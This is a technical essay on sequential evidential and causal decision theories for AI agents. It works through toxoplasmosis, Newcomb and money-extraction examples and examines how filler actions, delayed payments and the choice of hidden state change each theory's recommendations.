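At the last step, t = m, no later actions remain. The event Π_{m+1:m} then contains every history, so conditioning on it changes nothing, and both theories use μ(e_m | h_m a_m). They therefore agree on the last choice and on every one-shot problem. (The paper gives the condition for agreement as m = t + 1, but by its own definitions it is t = m.)

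With two steps, the difference between the theories comes down to one factor. Let c(e) be the probability, according to the model, that the agent responds to percept e in the way it plans to. Then

μ(e_1 | a_1, Π_{2:2}) = μ(e_1 | a_1) · c(e_1) / Σ_e μ(e | a_1) · c(e)

SPEDT starts from the probabilities that SAEDT uses and shifts weight towards percepts after which the planned response is likely.

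Neither theory simply recommends the policy with the highest value. The policy must also be time-consistent, which means that after every history h_t

π(h_t) = argmax_a V(h_t a)

where V is the theory's value function and the policy's later steps stay fixed. One finds such a policy by working backwards from the last actions, as in the umbrella example. The condition matters most for SPEDT, because a plan can be good news without being one the agent would carry out. In Newcomb's problem with looking, for example, it excludes a plan to look and then one-box regardless, which has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, because an agent that has seen the content prefers both boxes.

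### Sequential toxoplasmosis

The two theories recommend different choices when the agent in the toxoplasmosis problem can see a doctor before it meets a kitten. The notebook by Leike and Everitt gives the full model. The agent is infected with probability 0.5. It first chooses whether to see the doctor, which lowers its utility by 4 and removes the parasite. Both options have probability 0.5 whether or not the agent is infected, so this choice is not evidence about infection.

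An infected agent that skips the doctor falls sick immediately with probability 0.8, which lowers its utility by 10. Otherwise, it meets a kitten. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets the kitten. As in the one-shot problem, infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2, and petting adds 1 to utility. An infected agent that meets the kitten falls sick after the meeting, which also lowers its utility by 10.

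We begin with the kitten, where the theories agree. Given that the agent has skipped the doctor, it is infected and meets a kitten with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and is healthy and meets one with probability 0.5. An infected agent refuses with probability 0.2 and a healthy one with probability 0.8, so the joint probabilities with refusal are 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability of infection after a refusal is therefore 0.02 / 0.42 = 1/21, and refusing is worth −10/21, or about −0.48.

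For petting, the corresponding products are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability of infection is 0.08 / 0.18 = 4/9. Petting is worth 4/9 × (−9) + 5/9 × 1 = −31/9, or about −3.44. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to pet the kitten.

Now for the doctor. An agent that skips the appointment falls sick at once with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and meets a kitten with probability 0.6. SAEDT uses these numbers as they are:

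0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7 ≈ −4.29

This is worse than −4, so the action-evidential agent sees the doctor.

SPEDT also needs the probability of each planned response. The plan after meeting a kitten is to refuse, which has probability 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7. After falling sick, the agent has nothing left to decide, so the model adds a filler action. There are two possible fillers, each with probability 0.5, and the plan names one of them. The probability of falling sick at once, given the plan, is

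(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.2 / 0.62 = 10/31

and the value of skipping the doctor is

10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31 ≈ −3.55

The policy-evidential agent stays away from the doctor. (The paper's appendix once prints 20/31 for the probability of sickness, but it calculates the value with the correct 10/31.)

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
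| See the doctor | −4 | −4 |
| Skip the doctor, refuse the kitten | −30/7 ≈ −4.29 | −110/31 ≈ −3.55 |
| Skip the doctor, pet the kitten | −91/15 ≈ −6.07 | −131/19 ≈ −6.89 |

Everitt and colleagues explain that the SPEDT agent knows from the start that it would refuse to pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of health, and concludes that the doctor isn't worth the fee. The SAEDT agent draws the same inference only when it has a kitten in front of it.

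One reason to prefer the earlier inference is that the SAEDT agent can predict that its belief in being infected will fall on average, which should not happen if it has already taken all its evidence into account. The agent starts with a probability of infection of 0.5. If it skips the doctor, then with probability 0.4 it will learn that it is infected, and with probability 0.6 it will refuse a kitten and put the probability of infection at 1/21. The average of these later beliefs is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/21 = 3/7, or about 0.43. The belief drops because the agent planned the refusal all along but treats it as evidence only when it happens. Wyeth and Hutter have a similar reservation about joint AIXI, which they describe as a kind of action-evidential agent. They say its rule is arguably short-sighted because it ignores the agent's intended later decisions.

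### Changing the filler action

The SPEDT calculation uses 0.5 for the filler action after falling sick, a number unrelated to the parasites, doctors or kittens in the problem. According to a comment in the notebook, such actions are needed to bring the history to length 2. Neither the paper nor the notebook includes a calculation with another value, but it is easy to substitute one into the published formulas.

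Let q be the probability of the planned filler. The value of skipping the doctor and refusing the kitten becomes

( 0.4q × (−10) + 0.42 × (−10/21) ) / ( 0.4q + 0.42 ) = −(4q + 0.2) / (0.4q + 0.42)

Suppose first that the model needs no filler, because the history simply ends when the agent falls sick. Nothing can then go against the plan after sickness, so q = 1. The probability of falling sick at once is 0.4 / 0.82 = 20/41, and the value is

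20/41 × (−10) + 21/41 × (−10/21) = −210/41 ≈ −5.12

Seeing the doctor still means a loss of 4, since it leads to only one percept and the filler after it cancels. The policy-evidential agent now goes to the doctor. (With two fillers, every action must have positive probability, so q cannot be exactly 1, but 0.999 gives nearly the same value.) The agent's choice changes at q = 37/60, or about 0.62. SAEDT isn't affected, because its prediction of whether the agent will fall sick never conditions on the filler.

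Now suppose that there are two fillers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and that the agent plans the unlikely one. The probability of falling sick at once is

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.42) = 0.04 / 0.46 = 2/23

and the value is

2/23 × (−10) + 21/23 × (−10/21) = −30/23 ≈ −1.30

The agent has reduced its estimated chance of falling sick at once from 40% to under 9% by planning to take an unlikely but meaningless action if it falls sick.

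Everitt and colleagues consider this kind of trick when they ask whether a SPEDT agent could make rain less likely by planning a highly improbable action in case of rain. They answer no, because most such plans would not be time-consistent. If it did rain, the improbable action would usually not be the best one. This is a good argument about actions with consequences, but a filler has none. After falling sick, the agent gets 0 from either filler, so both maximize its value and the condition permits either plan.

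It permits policies that differ on whether to see the doctor. If the agent plans the likely filler, then q = 0.9 and skipping is worth −190/39, or about −4.87, so the best first action is to see the doctor. If it plans the unlikely filler, the best first action is to skip. Each policy prescribes a best action after every history, given the rest of the policy, so both are optimal and time-consistent by the definition. Choosing the policy with the higher value means skipping the doctor.

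A rule for ties, such as requiring an indifferent agent to plan the action its model considers most likely, does not solve this, because the problem remains when a trivial preference breaks the tie. Suppose the agent can lie on its left or right side after falling sick, and its model gives these actions probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the right side is very slightly more comfortable, the only time-consistent plan is to lie on the right, and the agent skips the doctor, whereas it goes if the left side is more comfortable. A trivial difference in comfort would therefore decide whether the agent accepts a loss of 4 to avoid an illness with a loss of 10.

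Another reply is that the model is wrong, because an agent that always picks the unlikely filler should expect to pick it. But once the agent expects this, the other filler becomes unlikely and planning it becomes the better news. An agent that picks the highest-valued plan always prefers the filler it expects less, so it cannot have an accurate model in which it reliably picks one of them.

### Acting as planned and having the plan

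The trouble comes from the event Π, "this history is consistent with the policy", which is different from the event "I am an agent with this policy". A history can be consistent with a policy either because the agent follows the policy or because the situation in which the agent could have departed from it never arose.

The case without a filler shows this most clearly. An infected agent that skips the doctor has a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 of producing a history consistent with "refuse the kitten", mostly because it usually falls sick before it can meet one. A healthy agent always meets a kitten and refuses it with probability 0.8. Such a history is therefore slightly more likely for an infected agent, and conditioning on it raises the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.84 / 1.64 = 21/41. A history in which the agent never pets a kitten is thus weak evidence of illness, even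 though being disposed to refuse kittens is a sign of health.

Adding a filler with probability 0.5 creates an artificial test for agents that fall sick. Half of them fail it, so the infected agent's probability of consistency drops to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the probability of infection drops to 0.44 / 1.24 = 11/31. The agent loses 10 if it is infected and nothing otherwise, which gives the published value of −110/31. Without the filler, the same plan was slightly bad news, so all of the apparent good news comes from the filler.

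The effect doesn't even need a hidden state. Suppose that it rains with probability 0.5, that going out costs 10 if it rains, and that staying at home always costs 2. In the evening the agent marks its diary with a tick or a cross, which has no consequences. Its model gives a tick probability 0.9 and a cross 0.1, whatever the weather. If it goes out and plans a cross for rain and a tick for dry weather, the probability of rain given consistency with the plan is

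(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

The policy-evidential agent values going out at −1 and leaves the house, while the action-evidential agent values it at −5 and stays at home. Everitt and colleagues observe that SPEDT can disagree with SAEDT even when there is only one hidden state. In this example the agent could learn nothing about itself from its plan, so the disagreement cannot be about what kind of agent it is.

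*Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives an example of the same difficulty outside this framework. There are two equally likely observations and two equally likely actions, and the action is independent of the observation. Conditioning on "if I make the first observation, I take the first action" removes one of the four equally likely cases. The probability of the first observation then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the choice of action should not affect it.

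Abram Demski develops the point in *The Happy Dance Problem*, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant. An agent receives a pile of money with probability 0.5 and can then do an embarrassing dance. The money is worth $1,000 without the dance and $900 with it. The agent expects to dance, assigning probability 0.4 to money and dancing and 0.1 to money and not dancing. Conditioning on "if there is money, I dance" removes the 0.1, which leaves an expected utility of 0.4 / 0.9 × $900 = $400. Conditioning on "if there is money, I don't dance" removes the 0.4, which leaves 0.1 / 0.6 × $1,000, or about $167. So the agent plans to dance, as if refusing would make the money less likely. If dancing has no influence on the money, the correct values are $450 for dancing and $500 for not dancing.

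Neither post discusses SPEDT, but the faulty step is the same. In a two-step problem, Π is a collection of such "if" statements, one for each possible first percept.

Garrabrant's remedy is to set the probability of the planned action to 1 after the observation and leave the observation's probability alone. For a whole policy, this means setting every planned action's probability to 1 and keeping each percept's probability given the history and the action. The resulting expected utility is the action-evidential value, so it is again −30/7 in sequential toxoplasmosis. This removes the filler effect, but the agent can no longer learn from its plan about percepts that come before the planned action. Garrabrant notes that this looks bad in Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, where what the agent would do on seeing the million is evidence about whether it will see it.

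### Making the disposition a variable

If it matters what kind of agent one is, the model can include this directly. MacDermott and colleagues do this in their causal graphs by giving each variable a parent that fixes how the variable responds to its other parents. For a decision, this parent is the decision rule, and an evidential agent can condition on the rule instead of the action.

In sequential toxoplasmosis, let d be the agent's disposition, either to pet a kitten or to refuse. The parasite influences the disposition, and the disposition determines what the agent does if it meets a kitten. We keep the old numbers, so an infected agent is disposed to refuse with probability 0.2 and a healthy one with probability 0.8. An agent has its disposition whether or not a kitten ever appears. Conditioning on a disposition to refuse gives

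P(infected | d = refuse) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

If the agent skips the doctor, it loses 10 when infected, either at once or after refusing a kitten, and loses nothing when healthy, so the value of skipping is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. The agent skips the doctor, now for the reason Everitt and colleagues give.

The filler no longer matters, because a disposition to choose one filler over another is equally common among infected and healthy agents, so its probability cancels from the numerator and denominator. The foreseeable change of belief also disappears. The agent starts with a probability of infection of 0.2. It falls sick at once with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and otherwise refuses a kitten and lowers its probability of infection to 1/21. The average is 0.16 + 0.84 × 1/21 = 0.2, which equals its starting probability.

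The original formula also returns −2 if one sets the filler's probability to q = 0.2. To see why, let r be the share of agents that would have refused a kitten among those that fell sick before meeting one. When one computes the probability of infection given a disposition to refuse, r appears exactly where q appears in the SPEDT formula. A modeller who assigns a probability to the filler therefore implicitly makes an assumption about how these agents would have treated a kitten. Setting q = 0.5 assumes that half would have refused, although in the model only a fifth of infected agents refuse when they do meet one. Setting q = 1 assumes that all of them would have refused.

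| Planned filler's probability, or share r that would have refused | Probability of infection given the plan | Value of skipping the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3/23 ≈ 0.13 | −1.30 | Skip |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −2.00 | Skip |
| 0.5 | 11/31 ≈ 0.35 | −3.55 | Skip |
| 0.9 | 19/39 ≈ 0.49 | −4.87 | See the doctor |
| 1 | 21/41 ≈ 0.51 | −5.12 | See the doctor |

The original model does not specify r, because it gives probabilities only for what agents do in situations they reach. Getting r = 0.2 requires the extra assumption that infected agents who fall sick early have the same dispositions as infected agents who do not. This is plausible here, since early sickness is a matter of chance in the model. If the parasite worked faster in agents that are fond of cats, r would be lower.

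Demski objects to this kind of repair in general. He writes that adding a policy variable and filling in the probability of everything given each policy is "just cheating", because one must already know how to condition on a policy to fill in those probabilities. He instead uses statements about what the agent's code would do on a given input, which are true or false even if the input never arrives. In the happy dance problem, such a statement is independent of the money, while in Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, the predictor makes the two depend on each other. But he concedes that it is unclear where an agent's beliefs about that dependence should come from.

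In the kitten example, an experimenter could at least look for the missing number. MacDermott and colleagues point out that conditioning on a decision rule requires only observational data, provided the data include the rule. An observer would therefore have to find out how agents that fell sick early would have responded to a kitten, for instance by running their code on that input.

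## Causal decision theory over a sequence of actions

Causal theorists can extend their theory to a sequence of actions in several incompatible ways, depending on how the agent should treat an action it has already taken. Everitt and colleagues define only one sequential causal decision theory (SCDT). An evidential agent has to settle how much of its own plan counts as evidence, but a causal agent seems not to, because it evaluates an action as an intervention, which gives it no evidence about the parasite or the predictor. Everitt and colleagues support their single definition with a proof that intervening on one action is equivalent to intervening on a whole policy. The proof is sound, but it concerns only the next percept and doesn't settle how to treat past actions.

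### The causal value function

SCDT takes the recursive value function and uses the interventional probability for the next percept. The causal value of taking action a_t after history h_t and then following policy π is

V_cau(h_t a_t) = Σ_{e_t} μ(e_t | h_t, do(a_t)) · ( u(e_t) + V_cau(h_t a_t e_t) )

Again the value is zero once the lifetime m is over, and the theory recommends a policy that is optimal and time-consistent for this value function. Over the hidden states, the probability expands to

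μ(e_t | h_t, do(a_t)) = Σ_s μ(s | h_t) · μ(e_t | s, h_t a_t)

The agent predicts the percept from the belief about s that it held just before acting. SAEDT would use μ(s | h_t a_t), the same belief updated on the action.

A causal agent can still learn from what it sees. In the sequential toxoplasmosis problem, an agent that skips the doctor falls sick at once with probability 0.4 and meets a kitten with probability 0.6. Meeting the kitten lowers the probability of infection from 1/2 to 1/6, because most infected agents fall sick before they would meet one. Petting the kitten doesn't change this probability, so petting is worth 1 − 10/6 = −2/3 and refusing is worth −10/6. The agent would therefore pet the kitten, which makes skipping the doctor worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−2/3) = −4.4. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so the causal agent makes the appointment.

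Should the agent intervene on its whole policy instead of one action at a time? Intervening on every action from step t to step m gives the later percepts the joint probability

μ(e_t … e_m | h_t, do(π)) = Σ_s μ(s | h_t) · Π_{i=t…m} μ(e_i | s, h_i π(h_i))

Summing over all the later percepts, starting with the last, gives the probability of e_t alone. The percept e_m occurs only in the last factor, and the probabilities in that factor sum to 1, so summing over e_m removes the factor. The same happens with e_{m−1}, and so on back to e_{t+1}. This leaves Σ_s μ(s | h_t) · μ(e_t | s, h_t a_t), which is the probability the agent gets by intervening on the next action only. This result is Proposition 7 of Everitt and colleagues.

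By the same argument, a filler action cannot mislead a causal agent as it misleads a SPEDT agent, because an intervention deletes the probabilities of the planned actions.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that causal theory has only one natural sequential extension, because a causal agent does not treat any of its own actions as evidence. But when they introduce the evidential theories, they write that past actions are evidence about the hidden state for all their agents, and the value function is consistent with this second statement.

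### How an action turns into evidence

At step 2, the history contains the first action and the first percept. The agent's belief about the hidden state is then

μ(s | a_1 e_1) ∝ μ(s) · μ(a_1 | s) · μ(e_1 | s, a_1)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The factor μ(a_1 | s), which the agent ignored when it predicted e_1, is back. The notebook by Leike and Everitt does the same: its function for the causal value weights the step-2 belief by the probability of the step-1 action. SCDT thus treats an action as an intervention when predicting the percept right after it, and as evidence when predicting every later percept.

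This matters when a reward arrives late. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses its boxes at step 1, sees a blank screen, takes a filler action and then gets the money. The prior and the predictor's error rate are the same as in the one-shot problem, and the filler action is equally likely whatever the box contains. The blank screen is certain and worth nothing, so all the value comes from step 2. By then the choice is part of the history, and the probability of a full box is 0.99 after one-boxing and 0.01 after two-boxing. SCDT therefore values one-boxing at 990,000 and two-boxing at 11,000, the same values that evidential decision theory gives.

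Intervening on both actions together gives a different result, because the weight on each hidden state stays at its prior:

Σ_s μ(s) · Π_{i=1,2} μ(e_i | s, h_i a_i)

On this calculation, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000, as in the one-shot problem. So an SCDT agent takes both boxes if the money comes at once and one box if it comes a step later, although the delay does not change the causal relationships. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss such a case, but the numbers follow from their formula.

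The same thing happens in the toxoplasmosis problem. If petting the kitten is pleasant now and the illness appears a step later, SCDT gives the evidential values and the agent doesn't pet it, whereas intervening on the whole plan gives the one-shot causal values and the agent does. The version with the delayed illness is arguably the more natural model, since an illness usually takes longer to appear than the pleasure of petting a kitten.

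This effect cannot appear in the published sequential examples, because the first action in each has probability 0.5 in every hidden state and so is not evidence about anything. The second action may well be evidence, but the payment follows immediately and the problem ends.

Proposition 7 misses the effect because it compares the two kinds of intervention only on the next percept. Both give the blank screen probability 1, but they give different probabilities for the percept after it. Before it one-boxes, the agent assigns probability 0.5 to a full box, and it is certain that one uninformative percept later it will assign 0.99. A causal theorist can accept the later belief, since the act is evidence about the box, but she should not accept using that belief to evaluate the act itself, as the recursion does.

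### Intervening on the whole plan

An obvious repair is to evaluate complete plans by joint intervention without changing how the agent updates its beliefs later. The agent then two-boxes however late the payment is. When it reaches step 2, it updates on its whole history, including its own first action, and evaluates the remaining steps by a new joint intervention.

However, the agent may no longer want to carry out its plan. Suppose it meets the kitten at step 1, with the usual probabilities, and immediately gains 1 if it pets the kitten. At step 2, it can take a treatment that removes the parasite, at a loss of 5.5. Without the treatment, it loses 10 if it is infected.

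Before acting, the agent puts the probability of infection at 0.5, so staying untreated costs 5 on average, slightly less than the treatment. The four plans have these values:

- pet, no treatment: 1 − 5 = −4
- pet, treatment: 1 − 5.5 = −4.5
- refuse, no treatment: −5
- refuse, treatment: −5.5

The agent plans to pet the kitten and go untreated. After petting the kitten, it treats having done so as evidence and puts the probability of infection at 0.8. Staying untreated now has an expected loss of 8, so the agent wants the treatment, even though it has observed nothing unexpected since making its plan.

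Predicting its change of mind does not help the agent much. It compares petting followed by treatment, at −4.5, with refusing to pet and staying untreated, at −5, so it still pets and ends up 0.5 below the plan it wanted. Before meeting the kitten, it would give up anything up to 0.5 to make the treatment unavailable.

An SCDT agent avoids this because it already uses the later belief at step 1. It values petting at 1 − 5.5 = −4.5 and refusing at −2, so it refuses, stays untreated and never changes its mind. But SAEDT assigns the same values. The recursion makes the agent time-consistent by letting it reason evidentially about everything beyond the next percept.

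### Never counting one's own actions as evidence

The alternative is to treat an action permanently as an intervention, so that the agent updates on the effects of its actions but never on the fact that it took them. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) argues for this with the example of a statistician who fits a model to an observation x_1 and then draws a simulated value x_2 from the model. She would never treat x_2 as further data, because it only reflects what the model already contains. Suppose the source she is studying waits for x_2 and then produces an observation x_3 that depends on it. She should learn from x_3, and she needs to know x_2 to interpret it. Her calculation should therefore include the probability of x_3 given x_2, but not the probability of x_2.

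Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, apply this to AI systems that predict the next item in a sequence and then act on their own predictions. Everitt and Hutter are among the authors. They set the two ways of updating side by side, here in the notation of the one-shot model:

P(s | a, e) ∝ P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

P(s | do(a), e) ∝ P(s) · P(e | s, a)

In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A system that has learned from the expert's behaviour, but cannot see where the prize is, picks a box at random. If it conditions on its choice, it becomes certain that it has picked the prize, because the expert never opens the frog's box. If it treats the choice as an intervention, its probability of having picked the prize stays at 50%.

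A longer example has five slot machines, one of which pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A noisy expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If an imitator conditions on its own choices, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that that machine is the best, relative to any other given machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss only divides those odds by 3, so the imitator grows more confident in a machine even when it doesn't pay. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the imitator conditioned on its choices, it settled on the best machine once and on a wrong one twice. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the odds calculation explains why conditioning can make the imitator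 settle on a wrong machine.

The agents in these papers imitate experts and do not maximize expected utility, but a causal agent can update the same way they do. The percepts then have probability Σ_s μ(s) · Π μ(e_i | s, h_i a_i), which contains no probabilities of actions. This is a dualistic environment, in which the agent only has to maximize expected utility and a plan that is best at the start stays best. In the treatment problem, the agent pets the kitten, still assigns probability 0.5 to infection and goes untreated, as planned. AIXI treats actions as labels that select a distribution and not as random variables, and Ortega and colleagues point out that control theory and reinforcement learning have always done so.

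| How the agent treats its own actions | Newcomb with late payment | Kitten, then treatment |
|---|---|---|
| SCDT: as interventions for the next percept, as evidence afterwards | One-boxes | Refuses the kitten, stays untreated |
| Joint intervention on the plan, past actions as evidence | Two-boxes | Pets, then abandons its plan and takes the treatment |
| As interventions for good | Two-boxes | Pets, stays untreated |

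Whether the agent may ignore its past actions as evidence about the hidden state depends on whom the factor P(a | s) describes. In the prize-or-frog problem, it describes the expert, who knew where the prize was. The imitator did not know, so its choice is independent of the hidden state, and conditioning on that choice is a mistake. In Newcomb's problem, the factor describes the agent itself, whose action the predictor has predicted. An agent that has just taken both boxes and still expects a full box with probability 0.5 is therefore ignoring evidence about the prediction.

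The kitten is a harder case. If every agent of this design pets every kitten it meets, petting is not evidence of infection, and half of the agents that pet are infected. Ignoring the action gives the right belief, but only because the model's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 do not describe such agents.

### Is causal theory dynamically inconsistent?

Philosophers have argued about the same difficulty without the formalism. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* describes and answers Newcomb Insurance, a case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if and only if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what the opaque box contains, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting that it was accurate wins $25 or loses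 $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet on accuracy | 125 | −75 |
| One-box, bet on an error | 75 | 75 |
| Two-box, bet on accuracy | 25 | 25 |
| Two-box, bet on an error | 175 | −25 |

An agent that trusts the predictor will bet on accuracy once it has chosen, so it ends up with one of the two plans that include this bet. But whatever the prediction was, two-boxing and betting on an error pays $50 more than one-boxing and betting on accuracy, and one-boxing and betting on an error pays $50 more than two-boxing and betting on accuracy. The usual argument for two-boxing, Ahmed points out, relies on the same kind of comparison. He argues that if it is wrong to choose an act when another would certainly have paid more, it should also be wrong to carry out a sequence of acts when another sequence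 would certainly have paid more. Since causal theory breaks the rule for sequences, he concludes, its defenders cannot appeal to the rule for single acts.

An agent that treats its past actions as interventions follows the rule for sequences. With an even prior, it assigns a 50% chance to the predictor having been right, so it bets on an error and expects to gain $25. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the agent loses $24 on average. An agent that learns from its own choice bets that the predictor was right and gains $24 on average. A causal agent stays consistent by not treating its past actions as evidence, but anyone who knows how accurate the predictor is can make money from the agent.

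Schwarz instead rejects the rule for sequences. He argues that an agent controls only its present act and should regard its later acts as it would regard somebody else's. When two prisoners both defect, each knows that another combination of acts would have been better, but neither could have brought it about alone. The same is true of one agent acting at two different times. On this view, the argument for two-boxing still holds because it concerns what the agent can do now.

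This position is consistent, but it makes the advice depend on whether the agent faces the two choices together or one after the other, even if nothing happens in between. Schwarz accepts this, arguing that an agent controls both acts only when it faces the choices together. In a follow-up, Schwarz adds that a plan can maximize causal expected utility only as long as the agent believes it won't choose that plan. Two-boxing and betting on an error looks best to an agent that expects to one-box. Once the agent has taken both boxes, it no longer expects to win the bet, so the plan no longer looks best. Requiring an agent to carry out every plan that maximizes causal expected utility would therefore be too demanding.

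*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case that is harder to dismiss. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes contains money with probability 0.25, so a purchase loses 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25 on average. But at least one box contains money whatever the seller predicted, so the causal buyer's prior must give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of containing money. By his estimate that box is worth at least $1.50, which is more than its price, so he buys it.

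The loss can also be certain. Suppose the sale is on Tuesday, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. On Monday, the buyer regards Tuesday's choice as just another event. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20 to cancel. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

An SCDT buyer would not pay on Monday to cancel, because he also intervenes on Tuesday's action when he looks ahead. With an even prior over which box the seller expects him to take, he values the purchase at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so he buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. If he can open the box only a step after paying, he conditions on the purchase, values it at −$0.25 and does not buy. The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument treats his present act as an intervention and his future act as evidence. Proposition 7 compares intervening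 on later actions with leaving them open, and does not consider conditioning on them.

Oesterheld and Conitzer do not claim that every change of mind is irrational. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent will pay to commit itself to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, but will two-box afterwards because the examination ends its influence on the box. Evidential agents similarly change their minds when they see what is in a transparent box. But nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that could justify a change, and the buyer predictably loses money.

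One defence is that the buyer could choose by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict. That would work in the original case, but not if the seller sees whether he tosses a coin and empties the boxes when he does. Another defence is to allow only ratifiable choices, those that still look best to an agent who knows it will make them. No choice here is ratifiable, because a buyer who knows which box he will take would prefer the other. A more promising defence is to give the buyer several probability distributions over the boxes and have him judge each option by whichever one is worst for that option. He then buys nothing, yet still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but this gives up the single distribution μ on which all the sequential theories rely.

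Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, argues that a similar objection by Jack Spencer arises because causal theory treats present and future acts differently, and proposes a version that treats them alike. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) claims more broadly that, under the assumptions about belief that support the charge of inconsistency, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces the same charge. If so, we cannot choose between causal and evidential theory on grounds of inconsistency alone. The sure loss on Monday remains a more specific problem for causal theory, since evidential agents never buy a box and have nothing to cancel.

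### Newcomb's problem with a contract

Everitt and colleagues include one problem in which a causal agent appears to profit from thinking ahead. Before choosing its boxes, the agent may pay $300,000 for a contract that makes it pay $2,000 if it two-boxes. The predictor sees whether the agent has signed. Since two-boxing gains only $1,000, an agent that has signed will one-box, and the predictor fills the opaque box.

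In the model, signing makes the payments the same in both hidden states. The hidden state therefore cannot simply be the content of the box. It has to be something like what the predictor expects of the agent if there is no contract. With a prior of 0.5 for a favourable prediction and an error rate of 1%, the values are:

| Policy | Both evidential theories | SCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, one-box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
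| Sign, two-box | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, one-box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, two-box | 11,000 | 501,000 |

SCDT signs and one-boxes. The evidential agents would one-box anyway, so they have no use for the contract.

The causal result depends on the prior. If p is the prior probability that the opaque box will be full without a contract, SCDT values refusing and two-boxing at

p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000 · p + 1,000

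This exceeds $700,000 when p is greater than 0.699. A causal agent with a prior of 0.8 values refusing at $801,000, so it turns down the contract and takes both boxes. An evidential agent's decision also depends on its prior, but the threshold is much lower. If its prior is below about 0.023, it expects less than $700,000 from refusing and one-boxing, so it signs too.

A high prior is odd for the causal agent, which knows that it will two-box without a contract and that the predictor is good at spotting this. If it took its future choice as evidence, as the buyer on Monday does, the probability of a full box would be 0.01 at an even prior. Refusing would then be worth only $11,000, and the agent should be willing to pay up to $989,000 for the contract. An SCDT agent cannot reason this way, because it intervenes on its later choice and so learns nothing from it. It is willing to sign at $300,000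 because the modeller gave it a prior of 0.5.

### What belongs in the hidden state

SCDT also depends on which uncertainty the modeller assigns to the hidden state, while the evidential theories do not. Proposition 10 of Everitt and colleagues expands the percept probabilities of all three theories over s. The evidential expansions only rewrite probabilities of histories, which can be computed without knowing the hidden states. The causal expansion weights each state by μ(s | h_t), which does not condition on the current action, so its result depends on what the hidden states are.

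To see how much, merge all the hidden states into a single state s_0 by adding up their probabilities:

μ'(s_0, h) = Σ_s μ(s, h) for every history h

The new model gives every history the same probability as the old one, so the values of SAEDT and SPEDT do not change. But the new model has only one hidden state, which has probability 1 before and after any action, so SCDT uses the same percept probabilities as SAEDT and makes the same choices.

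In Newcomb's problem, the merged model contains only the 0.99 probability that one-boxing yields a million, and no longer represents whether the box was full or empty beforehand. Under SCDT, this probability counts as an effect of the action, so the agent takes one box. Delaying the payment also led to one-boxing, but left the hidden state in the model.

The two models fit the same observations of agents who choose for themselves, but they differ on what would happen if an experimenter assigned the choices by a coin toss that the predictor could not foresee. Half of those assigned to one-boxing would get the million if the box is a hidden state, while 99% would in the merged model. SCDT therefore needs causal information that the probabilities of histories do not contain. Ortega and colleagues make the same point by reversing an arrow in the prize-or-frog problem. If opening a box determined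 where the prize is, intervening on the choice would rightly make the agent certain of the prize.

Everitt and colleagues let the modeller decide what to include in the hidden state, and call a general principle for this an open question. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, start instead from a decision maker's preferences over interventions. They prove that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, she can be represented as maximizing expected utility in some causal model, and they state when that model is unique. An observer could thus infer an agent's causal beliefs from its preferences. This does not help a designer who has yet to give the agent its preferences, and it does not show whether the agent's causal beliefs are true.

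## Choosing a whole policy in advance

The sequential theories so far evaluate an action using the agent's current beliefs. An agent can instead compare whole policies once, before observing anything, and then follow the best one whatever happens. This is easy to state for a policy-dependent environment, which takes the policy as an input. The agent neither conditions on its actions nor intervenes on them.

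### Scoring a policy before the first observation

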